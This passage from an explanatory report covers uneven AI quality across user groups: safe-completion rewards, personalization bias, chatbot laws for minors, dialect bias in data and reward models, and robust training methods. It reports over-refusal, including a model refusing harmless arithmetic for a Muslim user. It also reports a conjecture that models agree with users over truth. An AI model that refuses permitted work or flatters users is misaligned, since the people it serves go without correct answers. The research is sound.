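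These theorems rule out exact equality, but they don't justify every large gap. In the nurse example, the gap in false refusals was 6 points even though harmful requests were equally common in both groups. A provider that attributes such a gap to the theorems should have to show how common harmful requests are in each group. It should also show that its labels are accurate, since a grader that mistakes a dialect for aggression would make harm seem more common among users of that dialect.

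### Safe partial answers

So far, the assistant has either answered or refused. It can also give the part of an answer that is safe. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. During training, one model scores how safe a response is and another scores how helpful it is, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is

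reward = helpfulness × safety.

A very helpful but clearly dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which multiply to 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general explanation without the dangerous details 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training favors the general explanation. A refusal can also earn a good helpfulness score if it gives a reason and suggests useful alternatives.

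The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The cleanest comparison was between two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained with the new method gave safer responses when the user's intent was unclear and was about as safe for other requests. Its helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, was more than a point higher for requests with harmful intent, but only slightly higher for harmless and unclear ones. These helpfulness averages cover only responses that the grader considered safe. In a separate test, people compared the two versions' responses to 2,000 requests. They rated 90 percent of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87 percent of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful 53 percent of the time and the old version more helpful 30 percent of the time.

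Partial answers can narrow the gap between groups by making each mistake less serious. In the example with calibrated harm scores, the assistant wrongly refuses 2 percent of the first group's safe requests and 3.4 percent of the nurses'. If it instead gave partial answers worth half a full answer each, the losses would fall to 1 and 1.7 percent, and the gap would shrink from 1.4 percentage points to 0.7.

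This is only an illustration, because Yuan and colleagues break down their results by intent and type of harm, not by user group. Judging the response instead of the user's intent might make identity matter less, but the reward models still take the request as input, including its dialect and anything the user says about themselves. Helpfulness also improved most on harmful requests, where a refusal doesn't count as a false refusal.

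Other methods try to improve refusals without changing when a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, aims to make refusals more explanatory and constructive. This should help anyone who gets a false refusal, but a group that gets more false refusals than others would still get more.

Partial answers also make a guarantee harder to audit, because a grader that accepts any safe answer would score a vague summary the same as a full answer. The provider should give partial answers a lower quality score or report the share of full answers in each subgroup.

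### Safety and usefulness when the model knows the user

Telling a model who the user is can change both its safety and its usefulness. Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024), in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, tested this for 31 kinds of user, defined by traits such as age, religion, race, gender and disability. Each model's system prompt stated the user's identity. They measured usefulness as accuracy on general knowledge, mathematics or programming questions, and safety as the share of unsafe requests the model did not comply with. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Mistral.

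Every model's results varied with the user's identity, but in different ways. Stating any identity made GPT-3.5 less accurate on general knowledge and GPT-4o more accurate. Describing the user as a minor typically made models safer, while describing the user as non-binary tended to make them less safe. One model, told that the user was Muslim, refused an ordinary arithmetic problem about renovating a house on the grounds that it promoted illegal activity.

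The researchers also found that models often confuse the user's identity with their own. After a bare statement of the user's identity, the model they tested made this mistake 77 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the wording. It never made the mistake when they first reminded it that it was an assistant, so they included the reminder in their main experiments. These results support the suspicion that some of Claude's strange replies in the study of invented biographies came from the form of the prompt.

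To summarize how much a model varies, Vijjini and colleagues define its personalization bias as

PB = √E[(safety − average safety)² + (usefulness − average usefulness)²],

where E averages over the identities. It is zero if every identity gets the same results. For the large open-weight models, it ranged from 1.63 to 4.76 points.

Instructing Llama 3.1 8B not to let its reasoning or safety depend on the user's identity lowered this bias from 3.53 to 1.84. But such instructions often made the model less useful overall, and the bias formula doesn't count losses that all users share. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses was less effective, lowering the bias of a version of Mistral 7B from 3.60 to 3.27, or to 3.17 when the training examples mentioned users' identities. No method eliminated the bias.

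The study includes only four intersectional identities, all tested on GPT-3.5. For three of them, safety was close to the average for the separate traits. Combining traits mostly had no dramatic effect on refusals, as in Khorramrouz and Levy's results, but four combinations are too few to rule out such an effect.

### Rules that differ by age

The formula for personalization bias penalizes the model for every difference between user groups, including extra caution with children. Some of these differences are deliberate, and a growing number are required by law. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted twelve US states that had passed laws on companion chatbots by September. Safeguards for minors are common in these laws, nine of which take effect in 2027.

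Two later laws go further. California's, signed on September 10, 2026, requires operators to determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. New York's, signed on October 28 and effective January 1, 2027, bans 12 categories of chatbot features for minors, including sexual content, encouragement of self-harm, simulated emotional relationships and flattery. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the ban also protects users whose age the company has not checked, and the law also covers products that aren't sold as companions.

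A subgroup guarantee can accommodate such rules if the grader uses different instructions for minors. Withholding something the law bans for a 15-year-old then counts as correct, while refusing the same user's question about photosynthesis counts as a false refusal. The promised minimum can still apply to every age group. Among the models Vijjini and colleagues tested, Llama 2 70B came close to this pattern, because its safety varied with the user's age but its usefulness hardly did.

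Adults whom the provider treats as minors are a harder problem. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that operators must either remove the restricted features for everyone or establish that a user is an adult. Suppose the stricter rules would block 10 percent of an adult's safe requests. If the provider wrongly treats 5 percent of native-speaking adults and 15 percent of non-native speakers as minors, perhaps because its software mistakes simple English for a child's writing, native speakers lose an average of 0.5 percent of their safe requests and non-native speakers lose 1.5 percent. These averages look small, but the misclassified adults keep losing 10 percent of theirs.

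A rule that is justified for children can therefore create an unjustified gap between groups of adults. To detect this gap, an auditor would have to treat adults under the stricter rules as a separate subgroup and divide it further by other traits, such as first language. New York's law may make this harder. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must delete users' age data after verification, so the auditor might have to ask users for their ages again.

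## Can training raise quality for the worst-served groups?

Training can raise quality for the worst-served groups, but it usually lowers average quality somewhat. In one set of experiments on images and text, accuracy in the worst group rose by 11 to 41 percentage points while average accuracy fell by 1 to 4. There is less evidence for assistants, because experiments on language models have mostly measured whether a model matches a group's opinions or tastes rather than whether it answers the group's questions correctly. Adjustments made when the assistant is used take fewer resources than training and can also help, but each addresses only some causes of a gap.

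### Where gaps can enter

Developers train a language model in stages, and gaps in quality between groups can arise at each one. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text from huge collections, mostly from the web. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 such collections for African American English. Their software found it in at most 0.18 percent of the documents in any collection, and in 0.007 percent of those in one large collection. The true shares are probably lower, because native speakers who checked a sample of the documents the software identified found features of the dialect in fewer than half.

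Before training, developers filter out text that looks toxic, badly written or foreign. Of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested, 13 were more likely to remove web pages in African American English than pages in the English typical of white Americans. The dialect text that remains is often unrepresentative. In one widely used collection, about 12 percent of it overlapped with hip hop lyrics. The study shows that the dialect is scarce and that filters make it scarcer. The researchers did not train models on different data, so the study does not show how much this scarcity lowers the quality of a model's answers.

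In a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training steers the assistant towards responses that the reward model scores highly. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. When software converted the prompts and responses to African American English, the models picked the better response 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For example, one model favored refusing to reveal a partner's iPhone PIN when the text was in standard English, but favored a response that gave a PIN after the text was converted.

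The software may have caused part of this drop. All 17 models scored standard English responses higher than the versions the software had converted into dialect. But when the models scored 2,365 dialect texts written by people and human translations of them into standard English, six favored the standard version, nine favored the dialect and two showed no clear preference. Those texts had no prompts, so neither test closely resembles normal use. Mire and colleagues suggest that accuracy was lower partly because preference data contains little of the dialect, but they did not test this.

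The people who rate responses may also contribute to gaps between groups. Raters who can't check an answer may prefer one that agrees with the user over one that is true, and training a reward model on such ratings would then make the assistant more likely to agree. This would most harm users who hold more misconceptions. The explanation remains a conjecture, and it only partly fits the experiment with invented biographies, because Claude also lost accuracy on science questions where the user had expressed no opinion to agree with.

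*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that averaging people's preferences harms minorities. The researchers had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different preferences and trained one reward model on all their choices. With equal numbers of raters, the model predicted 67 percent of the first group's choices and 70 percent of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72 percent of its choices but only 42 percent of the second group's, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

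### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, where the loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of E[loss(θ; x, y) | group g].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for the input and y for the right answer. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, solve this by giving each group a weight q and repeating three steps:

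1. Draw an example from one of the groups and calculate the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η sets the size of the step, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, and η is 1. After one update for each group, the weights are 0.40 and 0.60. After five each, if the losses haven't changed, they are 0.12 and 0.88. The model now learns mainly from the second group. The weights stop changing once the losses are equal.

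The researchers tried this on three tasks where a shortcut works for most examples. In one, the model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most photos of waterbirds had water in the background, and only 56 of 4,795 training photos showed a waterbird on land. The other tasks were recognizing hair color and judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. These are the average and worst-group accuracies, in percent:

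| Task | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| Hair color | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Sampling equally often from every group achieved most of the gain on images but none on sentences. On the bird photos, group DRO also lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points, which more than doubled the error rate, from 3.0 to 6.5 percent.

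The method can also fail when a large network memorizes its training data, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and no group stands out as needing more weight. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the hair-color model to that point, its worst-group accuracy was 41.1 percent with or without group DRO. Stopping the training early raised the group DRO figure to 88.3 percent. Separately, if one group's questions are inherently harder, its loss stays the highest however long the model trains, so the method keeps giving that group more weight, to the detriment of the others.

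### Preference training for several groups

MaxMin-RLHF applies the same idea to RLHF. With a separate reward model r for each group u, its objective is

max over π of min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here π is the assistant being trained and y is its response to prompt x. The last term penalizes the assistant for moving too far from the original model π₀. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the assistant on that group's reward model alone.

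The method doesn't need group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats. In tests with 60 simulated raters from two groups, it had sorted all of them correctly after four rounds.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, a small open model, for three pairs of groups. GPT-4 judged how often each group would prefer the new responses to the original model's:

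| Pair and group | One reward model, 10:1 raters | One reward model, equal raters | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, larger group | 55.1% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| 1, smaller group | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| 2, larger group | 54.0% | 53.7% | 54.5% |
| 2, smaller group | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| 3, larger group | 56.0% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| 3, smaller group | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

The smaller groups gained 10 to 15 points compared with the ten-to-one version, and the larger groups lost nothing. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have been trained on equal numbers of raters from each group, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Equal numbers alone account for about half to four-fifths of the gain. Each figure comes from only about 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points.

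Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, dispense with the reward model. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on the compared pairs themselves. The DPO loss is −log σ(β × h), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The number h shows how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. The robust version is

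min over π of max over g of average DPO loss in group g.

The algorithm reweights groups as group DRO does, but scales up the losses of small groups to compensate for how rarely their examples appear. It also adds the user's group to the prompt, so the assistant can respond differently to each group.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant of this method on Gemma 2B with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using 309 to 712 examples per country. Compared with the non-robust version, it lowered the worst country's loss and narrowed the gap between countries. They report little advantage when groups are equally large and equally difficult. To protect the average, they suggest minimizing (1 − χ) × average loss + χ × worst loss, where the developer chooses χ between 0 and 1.

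The method's initials, GRPO, also stand for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training method that compares several responses to the same prompt. That method isn't designed to protect groups of users, and *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes changing it to treat differing preferences more equitably.

### Newer methods

Training only on the worst-served group wastes what the model could learn from the others. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) instead gives every group a weight proportional to exp((1 − h)/0.1), where h is a running average of the group's past rewards. With only two groups, averages of 0.8 and 0.7 give them 27 and 73 percent of the weight, respectively.

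In tests on opinion surveys with three small models, this method improved the worst group's score by up to 28 percent compared with plain averaging. In one test, it also achieved a much higher average than training on the worst group alone, with only a slightly lower score for that group. Llama 3.2 3B had to rank survey answers as American demographic groups would. When it was trained on the worst group alone, that group scored 0.294 and the average score was 0.434. With the adaptive weights, the worst group's score was 0.009 lower, at 0.285, and the average was 0.065 higher, at 0.499.

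Other recent work changes the reward model. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) modeled different kinds of preference separately in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. In a controlled test, overall accuracy rose from 46.9 to 67.9 percent and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) adds fairness constraints to reward model training, such as requiring the model to match human preferences about equally often in every group. Such a constraint would directly address the kind of gap that Mire and colleagues measured.

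### Overlapping and unlabeled groups

Most of these methods assume that someone has listed the right groups. In the made-up example of four cells, all the single-trait groups get wrong answers equally often, so group DRO would have no basis for giving any of them more weight. The two worst-served cells would get extra weight only if the developer listed the combinations too.

Clustering raters, as MaxMin-RLHF does, requires no labels, but it groups people by taste. Two people who like the same kind of response would land in the same cluster even if the assistant answers one of them correctly far more often.

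Overlap between groups also makes it harder for the assistant to do well by each group's own standard. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a user may belong to several groups but can receive only one response. Training separately for every pattern of membership in K groups could mean solving 2ᴷ problems, each with little data. Their algorithm keeps one set of response probabilities per group and answers each user from a weighted mix of the sets for that user's groups. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but doubles when the smallest group's share of users halves.

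They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on traits such as age and gender. The worst-served group got about 93 percent of the satisfaction it would have got from the best single policy for that group. A standard method trained on the whole population achieved about 78 percent, worse than the 89 percent from serving coffees at random, so optimizing for the average had harmed some groups. However, choosing among four coffees is much easier than writing an answer, and the method needs data on each user's groups when it responds.

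### How much data several groups require

Learning theorists call the problem of training one model to do well on k groups at once multi-distribution learning. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao studied it in *On-Demand Sampling* (2022), where the learner decides as it goes along which group to sample next. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) and Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, later showed that the number of examples needed is about

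(d + k)/ε²,

where d measures the complexity of the class of models and ε is how far the worst group's error may exceed the lowest achievable worst-group error. This is the best possible rate, apart from minor factors.

With d at 1,000 and ε at 0.05, training a model for one group takes about 400,000 examples, and training a single model for 32 groups takes about 413,000. Training a separate model for each of the 32 would take 12.8 million. A shared model needs far fewer examples because it can learn most of what it needs from any group, and each extra group requires only enough data to show whether the model is failing there. These figures leave out constants, and nobody knows a useful value of d for a large language model.

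The savings depend on repeatedly collecting more data from the groups for which the model does badly. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) gives a method that needs roughly √k rounds of collection for k groups, or about 6 rounds for 32 groups and 32 for 1,024. If each round means recruiting people and paying experts to grade answers, that could take years. The best methods also produce a randomized combination of models. Zhang and colleagues show that requiring a single fixed model from the original class can take far more data.

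### Changes at the time of use

A provider can also leave the model alone and change what happens to each request.

Software could rewrite requests in standard English before the assistant reads them. Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which some speakers of African American English describe the frustration of doing this themselves. The benefit may be small, since GPT-4o mini lost at most about 2 points of accuracy on questions in that dialect, and a perfect rewrite could recover no more than that. A careless rewrite could change the question, for example by turning "he be driving," which means that he drives regularly, into "he is driving." Rewriting only the requests that seem to need it is also unreliable. Deas and colleagues used software to label texts as African American English, and native speakers found features of the dialect in only 23 percent of the texts it labeled most confidently.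 For non-native speakers, rewriting can correct spelling but can't supply missing details. Every rewrite also adds a delay and the cost of another model call.

Withholding the user's identity and memories takes almost no effort and can have a much larger effect. Removing the biography would have eliminated Claude's 26-point loss of science accuracy for the less educated Iranian user. But withholding personal details doesn't reduce gaps caused by the user's language or dialect, and it removes information some answers need, such as a pregnancy or a child's age. It can also hurt the groups it is meant to protect. In the coffee experiment, when Brodkey and colleagues ran their algorithm without data on people's groups, the worst-served group's share of achievable satisfaction fell from about 93 to 80 percent. A reasonable compromise is to supply personal details only when a request depends on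 them.

Sending low-confidence requests to a stronger model is the only one of these steps that can help whatever the cause of the gap. In the earlier example, it brought group B's accuracy almost level with group A's. If the groups are equally large, a quarter of all requests go to the stronger model. If that model costs ten times as much, the average cost per request rises to 3.5 times the original, compared with 10 times if everyone gets the stronger model. Group A's quality does not fall, though it may share the higher price, and group B waits longer for half of its answers. The method also depends on accurate confidence scores, so the provider may have to correct them first.
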